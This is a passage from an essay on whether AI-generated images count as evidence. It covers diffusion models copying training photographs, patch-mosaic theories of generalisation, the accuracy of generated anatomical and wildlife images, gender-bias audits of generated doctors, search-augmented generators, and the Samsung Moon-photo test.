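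The researchers found 94 copies within the distance limit, and checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye brought the total to 109. More than half were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, and most of the rest were products, logos and posters. The yield was small, about one copy for every 3,200 captions, even though they had picked the captions most likely to produce copies.

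Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The search concentrated on duplicates, so it could not show how often a model memorises a picture that appears only once. The researchers therefore also tested the pictures that differed most from all the others. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 they tested. Imagen, a larger Google model trained for longer on fewer pictures, reproduced 3 of 500, and all three appeared only once in its training data. It also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated pictures.

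### What the copy keeps

The recovered portrait keeps the photograph's link to its subject. If Lotz had worn a different jacket that day, the photograph would show it, and so would the copy. Nobody's beliefs about her appearance affected the copying. Magnus's argument about words does not count against this link, because the prompt works here like a search term. A misspelt name might fail to bring up the portrait, but it would not give Lotz a different face. Unlike a blended portrait, the copy also depends on how Lotz looked in front of one camera at one moment. Anyone who thinks we see Lotz in the Wikipedia photograph should therefore think we see her in this generated image too.

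The copy is about as good as a compressed file of the original as evidence of how she looked, but it is less reliable for small marks. If two pictures 512 pixels wide differed only because a mole filling a 20-by-20-pixel square had been painted out of one, they would be only about 0.02 apart, even if every value in the square had changed by half the full range. The copy's distance of 0.031 from the original therefore doesn't guarantee that every blemish survived.

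The bigger difficulty is that a viewer who has only the output can't tell that it is a copy. Nasr and colleagues also tried the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" and got a clearly recognisable Obama, but the four nearest training pictures were all more than 0.3 away, so the model had made a new picture. A viewer who assumed that both portraits recorded real sittings would be right about Lotz and wrong about Obama. Like Cohen and Meskin's honest stranger, the Lotz portrait is not much help to someone who can't pick it out from the others.

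A person with access to the model can do better by repeating the prompt with fresh noise. If the same picture keeps coming back, it is probably a copy. In Nasr and colleagues' ranking, the 50 clearest cases included no false alarms, but some occurred further down.

Comparing an output with the training data is the more direct check, but a close match does not prove copying. When the researchers ran a similar search on small models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures, nearly every output within a distance of 0.05 of a training picture showed a blue sky or a green landscape. Such pictures look alike even when none is copied from another. So the researchers checked whether an output was much closer to one training picture than to the next closest ones. One output was 0.06 from its closest match, but they counted it as new because many other training pictures were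 just as close. They counted another, 0.07 from its closest match, as a copy because almost all the others were more than 0.2 away. By this test, about a million generated pictures included copies of 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5 per cent of the collection.

Models can also copy part of a picture. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some outputs, which Webster calls template verbatims, repeat much of a training picture and change the rest. They are harder to detect because a checker must first find the original and then mask the parts that differ. They also appear in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. A partial copy resembles the photograph of Lincoln with a pasted hat, but it has no visible seam between the recorded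 and invented parts.

Copying often depends on the exact prompt. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on earlier findings that particular "trigger" words bring a training picture back, and presents a way to steer the model away from the copy during generation, without retraining. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) measures how much the caption matters, using 70 full copies and 24 partial ones from Webster's work on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The experiments give the model each picture's own caption, another picture's caption, or none. The mismatched captions identify pictures that the model retains even without the right words.

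If a company adopts a method to keep its model from copying training photographs, the same prompt could return a real photograph one month and an invented face, perhaps just as convincing, the next.

### Why most generated images are not copies

A network that estimated noise perfectly would do nothing except copy. In training, every noisy picture comes from a picture in the training data, so those are the only candidates that the network has to weigh. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out what follows. The best guess at the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures x₁ to x_n:

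x̂₀ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

Each weight w_i is proportional to

exp[ −‖x_t − √a_t × x_i‖² / (2(1 − a_t)) ]

A training picture gets more weight the closer its faded version is to the current noisy picture. The noise level 1 − a_t is in the denominator and shrinks as the image is generated, so small differences in closeness matter little at first and enormously near the end.

Suppose that every picture is a single dot, and that the training data contains one white dot (value 1) and one black dot (value −1). At a level where a_t = 0.5, generation has reached a value of 0.2, slightly nearer to white. The formula gives the white dot 64 per cent of the weight, so the guess is a grey of 0.28. Moving to a level where a_t = 0.9 changes the value to 0.26, and the white dot gets 99 per cent of the weight. Once the value is slightly closer to one training picture, it keeps moving towards that picture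 until it reaches it, and the same thing happens with a million photographs.

New pictures therefore exist only because real networks fall short of the perfect score. One reason is their size. Stable Diffusion had 890 million weights for 160 million training pictures. That is between five and six weights per picture, far too few to store them all.

Whether a model copies its training photographs also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces. The networks began to make good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying started later, after roughly 300 steps for every photograph, so a network with 1,024 photographs would start to copy at around 300,000 steps. Between these two points, the network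 makes good new faces, and this window widens as the training set grows. Larger networks started copying sooner.

A bigger set delayed copying even when every step used the whole set, so the delay can't be caused only by the network being trained on each photograph less often. Bonnaire and colleagues explain it by the order in which networks learn. They first learn the smooth part of the pattern, which is nearly the same for any large set of faces. They take much longer to learn the sharp detail that ties the formula to particular photographs.

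The same model can copy some pictures and blend others. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, explain this by how crowded the training data is around each picture. Let p be the chance that a random picture of the relevant kind falls close to a given spot, and let P be the number of training pictures. The chance that none of them falls there is

(1 − p)^P

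With a million training pictures and p at one in 100,000, about ten should fall nearby, so the network has neighbours to blend. The chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. With p at one in ten million, that chance rises to about 90 per cent, and any training picture that does fall there is alone. For pictures with very many values, Merger and Goldt derive a sharp threshold in a simplified model, with copying taking over wherever the expected number of neighbours, P × p, falls below one.

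Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of celebrities fit the theory. The models copied isolated pictures most often. As the researchers added training data, copying disappeared from crowded regions before sparse ones. They also found more copying in classes whose pictures vary more.

A prompt has a similar effect to a smaller training set because it narrows the pictures that matter, which helps explain the difference between Lotz and Obama. Very few training pictures match Lotz's name, and if one of them occurs many times, the network trains on it repeatedly without getting other pictures to blend it with. Obama's name matches thousands of different photographs. A model is therefore most likely to reproduce a training photograph of a person when the web holds one much-repeated photograph of them. For a person with many different photographs, it is more likely to produce a good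 likeness that doesn't record any real occasion.

### One face from two sets of photographs

An experiment by Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, shows how little a blended face depends on particular photographs. They split a collection of celebrity photographs into two sets with no photograph in common, trained one network on each, and had both generate images from the same noise.

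When each set held between 1 and 100 photographs, each network returned a near copy of one of its own training photographs, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000 photographs, the outputs still resembled a training photograph but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which resembled nobody in either set.

The middle case, a face that is mostly one real person's with some regions changed, is the most likely to mislead anyone who wants evidence. A viewer may recognize the person and then trust details that the camera never recorded.

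With 100,000 training photographs, replacing all of them with others of the same general kind hardly changed the generated picture, so it had no noticeable counterfactual dependence on any one sitter. A large opinion poll is similar. Its result depends on the people who answered, but a different random group would have given nearly the same result, so we can learn about the population from it but nothing about any particular respondent. Unlike a poll result, the generated face is a single sample from what the network learned, not a summary of it.

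Here, two networks trained on no photographs in common generate the same woman's face, down to the details. Their agreement is not good evidence that she exists, because they started from the same noise and had learned nearly the same thing about faces in general. Agreement between outputs that started from different noise would be a sign of copying, and Nasr and colleagues looked for that sign.

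Agreement between the networks doesn't show that what they learned is accurate, either. Kadkhodaie and colleagues distinguish variance, how much a network's results change with the training set, from bias, how far those results are from the truth. Their two networks show that variance can almost vanish. To study bias, they trained networks on artificial images for which they knew the best possible answer. The networks came close to it but kept some faint ripple patterns that the best answer would have removed. Two networks of the same design can therefore agree while making the same mistake about faces.

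Kamb and Ganguli explain how such a network produces a new picture. They study networks that decide how to change each pixel by looking only at a small neighbourhood around it, and that treat a neighbourhood in much the same way wherever it lies in the picture. Under these two restrictions, the formula for the best guess compares each patch of the noisy picture with patches of training pictures, rather than comparing whole pictures. Different parts of the output can end up matching patches from different photographs, forming a mosaic.

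The paper's simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one entirely black and one entirely white. A network that learned perfectly would produce only those two. A network that sees only neighbourhoods of three by three pixels can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its neighbourhood, and there are a huge number of these.

The theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli fed the same starting noise into their formula, which requires no training, and into trained networks, and compared the outputs dot by dot. For the best network on each of four collections of small pictures, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. The formula also reproduced mistakes made by networks trained on pictures of clothing, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. In the last stages of generation,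 each neighbourhood is less than about five dots wide, so one part of the picture becomes a leg without any information about how many legs there are already.

Most well-known generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. On a public model with attention, the mosaic formula still reached a typical agreement of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies whole pictures. The attention model often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. This work includes no comparable test of large generators that follow written prompts, so the mosaic account is well supported for small networks but only suggestive for the generators people use.

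For the small networks, the popular description of image generators as remix engines is closer to the truth than the artist Eryk Salvaggio allows in *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 3*, where he calls it wrong. The weights don't store patches to cut and paste, but the pictures come out almost as if they did.

Magnus conceded that nobody could match points on Lincoln's face to dots in the generated portrait. In the mosaic theory, every dot does match the centre of some training patch, so each can be traced, in a sense, to a training image. But neighbouring dots can come from different images, and the picture depicts a face only through the arrangement of all its dots. A patch of cheek may therefore trace back to light from a real cheek even though the whole face doesn't trace back to any one person. The two-network experiment suggests that even these patches could be replaced with patches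 from other photographs, presumably because a large set of faces contains many nearly identical patches of skin.

### A young woman in a forest, "by August Sander"

Writers on photography have disagreed about whether a generated image is still an index in Peirce's sense. Elcott and Trombley (2024) provide a good example for comparing their answers in *Generative Style*. They gave the prompt "a photo of a young woman seated in a forest by August Sander" to the standard Stable Diffusion model, to a version they had trained further, and to a series of mixtures of the two. Sander was a German photographer known for his vast portrait survey of the German people. At one end of the resulting row of images, the woman looks like the subject of an early twentieth-century portrait photograph, while at the other she is obviously computer-generated.

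Elcott and Trombley argue that no picture in the row is more photographic than the next. Photography has become one style among others for the model, so choosing between a daguerreotype and a gelatin-silver print is like choosing between a photograph and a cartoon. They call all the pictures data visualisations, closer to a bar graph made in PowerPoint than to a photograph from a digital camera. *The Most Generated Barn in America*, from Salvaggio's newsletter Cybernetic Forests, also separates AI images from photographs, but on the grounds that a camera had to be present for a photograph, while AI images "are not 'present' to anything".

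If the woman in the forest is a blend, they are right that the picture has no link to a sitter. In that case no woman sat for it, so no one's smile could have changed it, and the early-looking version is no better evidence of a sitting than the obviously artificial one. Sander's name in the prompt affects how the print looks, not its history.

The portrait of Lotz is a counterexample, though, if "AI cannot generate photographs" is meant to cover everything that image generators produce. It came out of the same kind of process as their other images, and it is a picture of her in the way that a reprint of a photograph is. Further training on a small archive could produce more such cases. To imitate the American photographers Dorothea Lange and Gordon Parks, Elcott and Trombley trained add-ons to Stable Diffusion on roughly 1,000 of her pictures and more than 1,400 of his. In the experiments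 with faces, models trained on sets of that size began to copy if training went on long enough. Add-ons are usually trained for far fewer steps, so Elcott and Trombley's "Lange" farmers may all be invented, but only a comparison with the archive could establish that for a particular farmer.

Other writers think the link survives but is less direct. Chuk (2024), in *Ontologies of AI Photography*, argues that AI images are made from materials that are indices, and that generation hides these connections without removing them, so an image has a "circuitous relationship" with many referents. Wasielewski, in *Light in the Distance*, calls generated images "a collective index" to the things cameras recorded in the training data.

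Wasielewski also questions how theorists of photography use Peirce. She draws on Martin Lefebvre, who argues that an index is always a likeness too, and that people who treat only photographs as indices overlook the traces of past things in paintings and computer graphics. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that being an index makes photographs unique, but it also creates a problem for her own proposal. If every kind of picture is an index of something, we can't tell whether to believe generated images just by calling them indices, and we have to ask what each one is an index of.

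The woman in the forest is connected to the training photographs as a whole, because a model trained only on pictures of barns would not have drawn her. It is hard to maintain that a blended picture like hers is also connected a little to each woman in those photographs, since exchanging all the individuals in the experiment with two networks left the face almost unchanged. A connection to the whole set can't single out one member of it, and a photograph is useful to a detective or a grieving son because it singles someone out. Similarly, a record of the average wind over a century is physically connected to the weather, but it doesn't help a sailor leaving harbour as Peirce's weathercock does by showing the wind's direction today.

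So the woman is best treated as a trace of the pictures the model learned from. *How to Read an AI Image*, published in the same newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, calls every AI-generated image "an infographic about the dataset". Salvaggio tested this claim in the journal version, also titled *How to Read an AI Image*. He generated faces with StyleGAN2, an older image generator, and formed hypotheses about the training photographs from what the faces had in common and what was missing. When he checked the hypotheses against the training set, he found them accurate.

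Elcott and Trombley report a similar discovery. As they increased the influence of their Parks add-on, a generated construction worker rose in the frame until the viewer was looking up at him against the sky. This heroic viewpoint runs through the photographs Parks took for the Farm Security Administration, the US government agency whose archive they used, but Parks did not mention it in his book on portrait photography. The worker never existed, so we can learn nothing from the picture about his face or his building site. But Parks's habit of photographing people from below made the low viewpoint more likely, so the picture is evidence of that habit, which anyone can check against his photographs.

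The comparison with a bar graph is imperfect. A reader can recover numbers from a bar graph because it has a scale and a rule for drawing the bars, but the picture of the woman in the forest has neither. Her hat might reflect how often Sander's sitters wore hats, how often strangers on the web attached Sander's name to other people's pictures, or just the random noise used to generate the image. Abell's colour negative is a closer comparison because it also carries information that an ordinary viewer can't read. Learning about the archive requires many outputs and some way to rule out other explanations, such as a company's content rules, which Salvaggio's method also considers.

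Commercial polish can further weaken the trace of a training photograph. Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI’s Mysterious “Black Box”?* compares generators on a prompt for a Lange photograph of a mother and child on the back of a truck. The pictures from older generators had garbled fingers and too many hands. DALL·E 3, Grok and Flux got the anatomy nearly right, but their pictures hardly recalled Lange.

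In *Mean Images*, the artist Hito Steyerl also regards the output as a statistical product that needs no physical link to its object, and adds that it converges on the average. She writes that such pictures "replace likenesses with likelinesses". She found photographs of herself in Stable Diffusion's training data, asked the model for "an image of hito steyerl", and got a picture of an elderly woman. She reads the result as showing "how society, through a filter of average internet garbage, sees me".

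Her own photographs were in the training data, but the picture generated under her name still did not look like her. The result for Lotz was a copy, and the result for Obama was a new picture with the right face. Anyone who defends the collective link has to accept that a photograph can be among the causes of a model without usefully affecting a picture that carries the name of the person photographed.

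It is less clear that the picture of Steyerl shows how society sees her. The model might have had too few pictures under her name and fallen back on general patterns it learned from faces, or the words of her name might have steered it towards pictures of other people. A single output can't show whether one of these explanations or hers is right. Her word "mean" can also mislead. e-flux's *Progression from the mean* explains it with the average South Korean household of 2.4 people, which matches no actual household. But a literal average of many faces is a blur, like the first estimate a diffusion model makes from pure noise, while the finished picture is one sharp sample. The proportions among many such samples are often skewed, but each sample is like one randomly chosen household rather than the average.

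Gallo (2026), in *The language of photography from certification of presence to certification of plausibility*, focuses on a picture's viewers rather than its origins. Barthes held that photographs certify presence. Gallo argues that photorealistic AI images certify plausibility instead, and she replaces his "that-has-been" with "that-could-be". On her account, plausibility comes from viewers' interpretation and is not a property of the image. Viewers accept the picture because it fits what they already know about the world, and its circulation on social platforms then seems to confirm it. She cites a study in which people misjudged 38.7 per cent of the pictures they saw, and others suggesting that recognition fails most where a picture combines familiar people and places with invented details.

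People find the woman in the forest convincing because the clothes, the pose and the tone of the print match what they expect of an old German portrait. But a generator can make a plausible picture from a false prompt as easily as from a true one, so plausibility is not even a weak form of the evidence a photograph gives. Suppose a resident of Mill Street finds a generated picture of a flood believable because it rained all night. The estimated 10 per cent chance of a flood already takes the rain into account. If the resident becomes more confident because the picture fits the rain, they are counting the rain twice.

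The process doesn't guarantee that a generated image shows something that could exist. Networks that assemble pictures from small patches have produced trousers with three legs, even though each patch was plausible on its own.

Finding out whether the young woman ever sat for Sander would require running the same prompt through the same model several hundred times with different noise. If the same woman in the same clearing kept appearing, she was probably copied from a training photograph, and a search of Sander's archive might turn up her name. If each run produced a different woman, the image could still be a partial copy, since her pose or the trees might come from a real portrait. In that case the archive would identify the copied part, but there would be no real sitter to find for the rest of the picture.

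## Generated pictures of a kind of thing: a heart, a bird, a doctor

Many useful pictures don't show a real individual. A field-guide illustrator usually paints the features that robins share, such as the red breast and thin bill, and leaves out the torn feather on the bird she studied. An anatomical drawing of the heart matches no patient's heart exactly, yet students learn from it where the valves are. So a generated image can teach someone what a heart, a bird or a doctor looks like even if it doesn't show a real one. Whether it does depends on whether the kind has the features in the picture and whether the viewer has reason to think so.

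### A puffin, a tree and a damselfly

A model has usually learned from far more examples than any illustrator has seen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Atlantic puffins have orange-striped bills. Suppose also that a model trained on thousands of puffin photographs would draw such a bill 95 per cent of the time if puffins have one, and 2 per cent of the time if they don't. Seeing one generated picture with a striped bill should then raise her estimate to about 92 per cent. Someone could learn about Lincoln's beard from a generated portrait in much the same way.

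Image generators also tend to exaggerate whatever is typical of a prompt, much as field-guide illustrators do on purpose. This helps when the picture is meant to show a kind of thing.

A study of tree identification offers some practical support for this view. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Suggests AI-Generated Images Could Support Conservation, but Real-World Data Remains Essential*, researchers trained a standard image-recognition program on mixtures of real and generated pictures of trees. The generated pictures improved the program's ability to identify trees when real photographs were scarce. Part of the gain may have come from extra variety in backgrounds and lighting, but the pictures probably would not have helped if most of them had shown the wrong bark and leaves.

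The program could learn from many pictures, so an odd mistake in one of them mattered little. A person who wants to know what a bird looks like will often look at only one or two, and, as Peirce complained about the drawing of a wheel, nothing in the picture shows whether a given feature came from real examples or was made up. Readers of a field guide cannot tell from the picture either, but they can rely on an illustrator who knew which features to include and an editor who checked the plate. A generated puffin has had no such check unless an expert looked at it afterwards.

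In *AI-generated images and their impact on birding* (2024), an essay in *British Birds*, Stephen Menzie describes asking Photoshop for "a wading bird with a crest, rendered in a realistic style". The feathers were more or less in the right places and the plumage was close to that of many real species, but the bird matched none of them. He suspects that many birders would accept it without a second look in a guide to a region they had never visited.

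The Star's *Why scientists are worried about AI-generated photos of animals* (2025) shows a photograph of a damselfly, the beautiful demoiselle, beside a generated version with the wrong number of legs, faulty wings and the wrong antennae. Anyone who remembers that insects have six legs will notice the first mistake, but people will notice the antennae only if they already know that this damselfly has very short ones, in which case they have little to learn from the picture.

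The strongest reason to doubt that beginners can learn kinds from generated images is that they lack the knowledge to catch small errors. General knowledge lets them reject the most obvious errors, but it doesn't cover the usually small features that separate one species from its relatives. The model has also probably had the fewest good examples of those features.

Real photographs can also lead a model to generate misleading pictures of a kind of thing. Puffins lose the bright outer parts of their bills after the breeding season and spend the winter at sea, where few people photograph them. A generated puffin will nearly always look as puffins do in summer, so a viewer who knows only generated puffins will be wrong about what the bird looks like for much of the year.

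### What experts found in the pictures

Medical anatomy is a good test of these worries because specialists can identify the errors in a picture. In *Art or Artifact*, Temsah, Alhuzaimi and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, on congenital heart diseases, which are structural heart defects present from birth. According to the summary by Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, 33 health professionals each rated 110 generated pictures of normal and defective hearts. They judged the anatomy incorrect or fabricated in 80.8 per cent of the 3,630 ratings, and the picture unusable for medical education in 78.1 per cent. The mistakes included invented blood vessels and missing valves.

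Nurses and junior trainees judged more of the pictures accurate than the other raters did, so the people with the most to learn from a heart diagram seem to have been the easiest to convince that one was accurate.

DALL-E 3 is now an old model. Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026), in *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, tested two newer systems, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on generating scans of children's heads and necks. They turned ten feared diagnostic errors in emergencies into 22 scenarios and asked each system for five pictures of each scenario, 220 in all. To imitate a trainee with no special skill at writing prompts, they used a short template that named the condition, the type of scan and the viewing plane. Eight specialist radiologists, who did not know which system had made which picture, marked the ones accurate enough for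 teaching.

Only 19 of the 220 pictures, or 8.6 per cent, were acceptable to more than half of the radiologists. GPT-5 made 14 of them and Gemini made 5. GPT-5's best pictures showed skull fractures and bleeding around the brain, and all eight radiologists accepted one of its fracture pictures. Gemini often surrounded the brain with structures that looked like ribs. In one picture the two halves of the brain resembled a pair of kidneys, next to something like a ureter, the tube that drains a kidney.

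Expert ratings are an imperfect measure of accuracy. The radiologists agreed with each other only moderately, and at least one of them accepted 59 of GPT-5's 110 pictures. The test was also hard, since uncommon emergencies in children probably make up a tiny part of any general model's training data. Nano Banana Pro, the image generator that Gemini used, does much better on more ordinary material. In *GenExam* (2025), which tests image generators on several school and university subjects, it scored 94.7 on biological structure and form, against 76.5 for the older GPT-Image-1.

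A plausible explanation of the gap is that the web has many textbook diagrams of cells and flowers but few scans of children with blocked brain shunts. When a model has seen too few examples, it fills in the rest from what it learned from more common pictures, just as it might draw a nose on a man who has none. If so, newer models will keep getting better at familiar subjects, but a beginner who moves from a common subject to a rare one won't see any change that would warn them the pictures are less reliable.

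A sharp AI-generated image can still be anatomically inaccurate. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, four generators scored between 1.99 and 2.00 for detail and clarity, as high as the control pictures. For anatomical realism and accuracy, the best generator scored only 0.80, and all four scored well below the controls.

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much a generator invents. It uses 1,300 scientific illustrations from Nature Portfolio journals, with a prompt for each written by someone with a doctorate. The researchers broke each illustration into objects, labels, layout, and relations such as an arrow from one part to another. They checked whether each element of a generated version had support in either the prompt or the original illustration. About 23 per cent of the objects that GPT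 Image 2 drew and about 19 per cent of those that Nano Banana Pro drew had no support in either.

An unsupported object isn't always a mistake, since a generator may add something true that the original left out. Also, a language model did the checking, though its judgements agreed well with people's. Still, a student looking at such a diagram should expect roughly one object in five to have come from neither the scientist's request nor the published figure, and can't tell which ones.

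The evidence about species is weaker, because researchers mostly use programs to judge the images. *REAL* (2025) takes 200 kinds of bird from a collection in which every photograph has 312 yes-or-no labels for features such as colour and shape. It lists the labels that are common within each species, then uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to check generated birds against the list. It tests this method against human judgements, but comparing a picture with a list of features isn't the same as having an ornithologist look for errors the list doesn't cover.

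Biologists have taken part in some of this work without grading the pictures. In *TaxaAdapter* (2026), 12 evaluators, some of them evolutionary biologists, gave an average of 4.25 out of 5 to a model's written summaries of what ten species look like. According to *TreeAdapter* (2026), the choice of judge matters because a general program for matching pictures with words separates similar species much less reliably than one trained on hundreds of millions of pictures of organisms.

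An automatic judge that makes the same mistakes as the image generator will miss them. Wang and colleagues describe a study of corneal transplant drawings in which human reviewers scored human-made illustrations at 97.1 per cent and the output of two AI systems at 29.2 and 37.5 per cent. ChatGPT-4o rated the AI drawings much more favourably than the human reviewers did. People who know birds therefore need to check high automatic scores for generated birds.

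### Who appears when someone asks for a doctor

Nearly all human hearts have four chambers, so even a badly chosen collection of heart pictures will show four. But the share of generated doctors who are men depends on which doctors people photographed, which pictures they posted, how they captioned them, and how developers changed the model afterwards.

A large collection of photographs can still be unrepresentative. *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (2025) points out that public picture collections mostly show farm animals as clean, healthy and outdoors, although most farm animals live indoors in crowded conditions. Each photograph of a hen in a meadow may be accurate, but someone who took such photographs as a representative sample would be badly wrong about how hens live.

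Audits of generated doctors find something similar. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), researchers made 50 pictures for each of 30 occupations. For a doctor, two of the models returned only men and a third returned 88 per cent men. For a nurse, the same two returned only women. *Seeing Is Believing?* compares pictures from two generators with NHS England's data across 30 medical specialties. Men made up 82 per cent of the generated doctors but 47 per cent of the real specialty doctors. The generators drew too few women in 28 of the 30 specialties and no female general practitioners.

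Lee, Morcos and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians*, made 1,000 pictures of American doctors with five generators and found a larger share of men than in the real profession. Although the sample is large, it doesn't necessarily reveal anything about doctors.

Suppose an auditor asks one model for "a doctor" 1,000 times and counts 900 men. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error gives:

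1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.019

The model's own rate for that prompt is therefore very likely between 88 and 92 per cent. With 100 pictures, the margin would have been about 6 points, and with a million, about 0.06. But the auditor has not observed any real doctors. Each picture is another draw from the same weights, and whatever information they hold about the share of men in medicine has not changed since training ended.

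The same point holds in terms of likelihood ratios. Write r for the model's rate and s for the share of men among real doctors. The pictures depend on s only through r, so extra pictures just bring the auditor closer to knowing r, and the evidence about s levels off at:

P(r = 0.9 | s = 0.75) / P(r = 0.9 | s = 0.5)

Suppose an auditor finds that about 90 per cent of a model's pictures of doctors show men. From experience with other models, the auditor thinks this rate would appear in 30 per cent of models if three-quarters of doctors were men, and in 20 per cent if half were. The finding then favours three-quarters over half by a factor of 1.5. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, three-quarters now has a probability of 60 per cent, and a million more pictures from the model would not change that. By contrast, 1,000 names drawn at random from a medical register, 750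 of them men, would favour three-quarters by a factor of more than 10^50.

So a rate can be some evidence about the world, and a defender of generated images could try to make it better evidence by working out how models distort such rates. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, asked 13 commercial models to draw people in 75 jobs and compared the 965 resulting pictures with labour statistics. In groups of jobs where men average 17, 50 and 81 per cent of American workers, the pictures showed men 22.5, 68.3 and 93 per cent of the time. The pictures ranked the groups correctly but overstated men's share in each. With a conversion table based on such figures, someone who found that 68 per cent of the pictures for a new job showed men could guess that the real share is about half.

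But the table would change from model to model. In Contreras's audit, the overall share of men ranged from 46.7 per cent for one model to 73.3 per cent for another. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* found a much wider spread for a single job. Women make up 27.3 per cent of fully qualified doctors in adult critical care in the United States, but they made up 78.3 per cent of those in DALL-E 3's pictures, 19.7 per cent in Stable Diffusion's and 9.3 per cent in Midjourney's. Anyone trying to learn the real figure from one of these models would have got an answer that depended on which model they used.

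Versions of the same model differ as well. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 81 per cent of the pictures from one version and 70 per cent of those from its successor. The share of men for a given job also typically varied by around 10 points or more in either direction across five neutral phrasings of the prompt, such as "a photo of" and "a headshot of". For some jobs the pictures reversed the real gender majority. For example, women make up 82 per cent of American social workers, but only 22 per cent of the social workers in one version's pictures.

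Sometimes the numbers nearly match. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, 69 per cent of the generated eye doctors were men, compared with 73 per cent in the US workforce. But the match could be checked only because somebody had counted the eye doctors. The conversion table would depend on such counts too, so a generated sample is least helpful for jobs that nobody has counted, where an estimate would be most useful.

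### Generators that look things up first

Until recently, an image generator's only information about damselflies or the medical profession came from its training. Several current systems can also search the web before they draw. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite among them.

*Gen-Searcher* (2026) describes how one such system works. A program called an agent reads the prompt, runs several rounds of web searches, and gives the facts and reference pictures it finds to an ordinary image generator along with the prompt. On a test of pictures that require factual knowledge, the agent raised the score of the generator Qwen-Image from 0.62 to 0.77.

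When an image generator can search the web, its drawing of the damselfly's antennae can depend on a page that an entomologist wrote. If the page describes them as very short and the generator draws them short, the viewer is relying indirectly on the entomologist's word. This makes the picture closer to testimony than to perception. It can be wrong because the page is wrong or because the generator doesn't follow the page. If the page is right about a feature 95 per cent of the time and the generator follows the page 80 per cent of the time, the drawing gets the feature right through the page 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 per cent of the time. It will also occasionally be right by luck. A generator that follows the page more closely still can't correct the page's errors.

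Following a source is difficult. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) lists three ways search results can spoil a picture: they can distort the layout, blend the identities of different things, or bring in the style of the reference picture. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) finds that for things too new to be in the training data, the harder part comes after the search, when the agent must tell the target from things that look like it. Sandpiper species also look alike, and an agent that picks a photograph of the wrong one will draw the wrong bird, however careful the drawing is.

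A source also covers only some of the picture. The page about the damselfly may give the length of the antennae and the colour of the wings but not the pattern of veins, which the system will then fill in from its learned prior. If the system shows its sources, though, a viewer can tell which features they support, which the beginner with the crested wader could not do. If it searches without showing what it found, more of the picture is likely to be right, but the viewer still can't tell which features are supported.

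Search would help with doctors as well. A generator that looked up NHS England's figures could respond to a request for a hundred specialty doctors by showing 47 men and 53 women, and a viewer who knew the source would learn the proportions of men and women in that job. The viewer would learn nothing more from a thousand pictures made the same way, because they would all be based on the same statistic.

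A picture of a particular event can gain from search in the same way. Suppose a resident asks for "Mill Street this morning", and the generator finds the council's flood report and draws water against the doors. On a dry morning it would have found no such report and probably drawn a dry street, so the likelihood ratio is above 1 and the picture is evidence of the flood, though no better evidence than the report. If the resident had typed "Mill Street under water", the generator would have drawn a flood whether or not there was one. The search would then have improved only the setting, perhaps with the right shop signs and lamp posts. Wu and colleagues warn that such accurate details can make a false claim harder to spot, since the generator can put a real street sign into an incident that never happened.

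## A phone picture of the Moon with detail the lens did not catch

A generator that looks up Mill Street on the web can draw the street without receiving any light from it. A phone camera receives light from its subject, but some phones also add detail that the lens did not catch. The best-known case began in March 2023, when a Reddit user called ibreakphotos set out to show that Samsung's photographs of the Moon were fake. Samsung had sold phones with a 100x zoom since 2020 and promoted them with sharp pictures of the Moon.

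### A blurred Moon on a screen

According to MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023), the tester downloaded a high-resolution picture of the Moon and removed most of its detail by shrinking it to 170 by 170 pixels, clipping the highlights (which turns the brightest areas a uniform white) and blurring the result. The tester then filled a computer screen with the picture, turned off the lights (according to TechSpot) and photographed the screen from across the room. The picture on the screen was a smudge, but the phone, a Galaxy S23 Ultra, produced a sharp Moon with craters.

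Blurring alone would have made a weaker test, because software can partly reverse a blur. Shrinking and clipping delete detail. At 170 pixels across, each pixel covers at least 20 kilometres of the Moon. Once clipping has turned two shades of grey white, no calculation on the picture can recover the difference between them.

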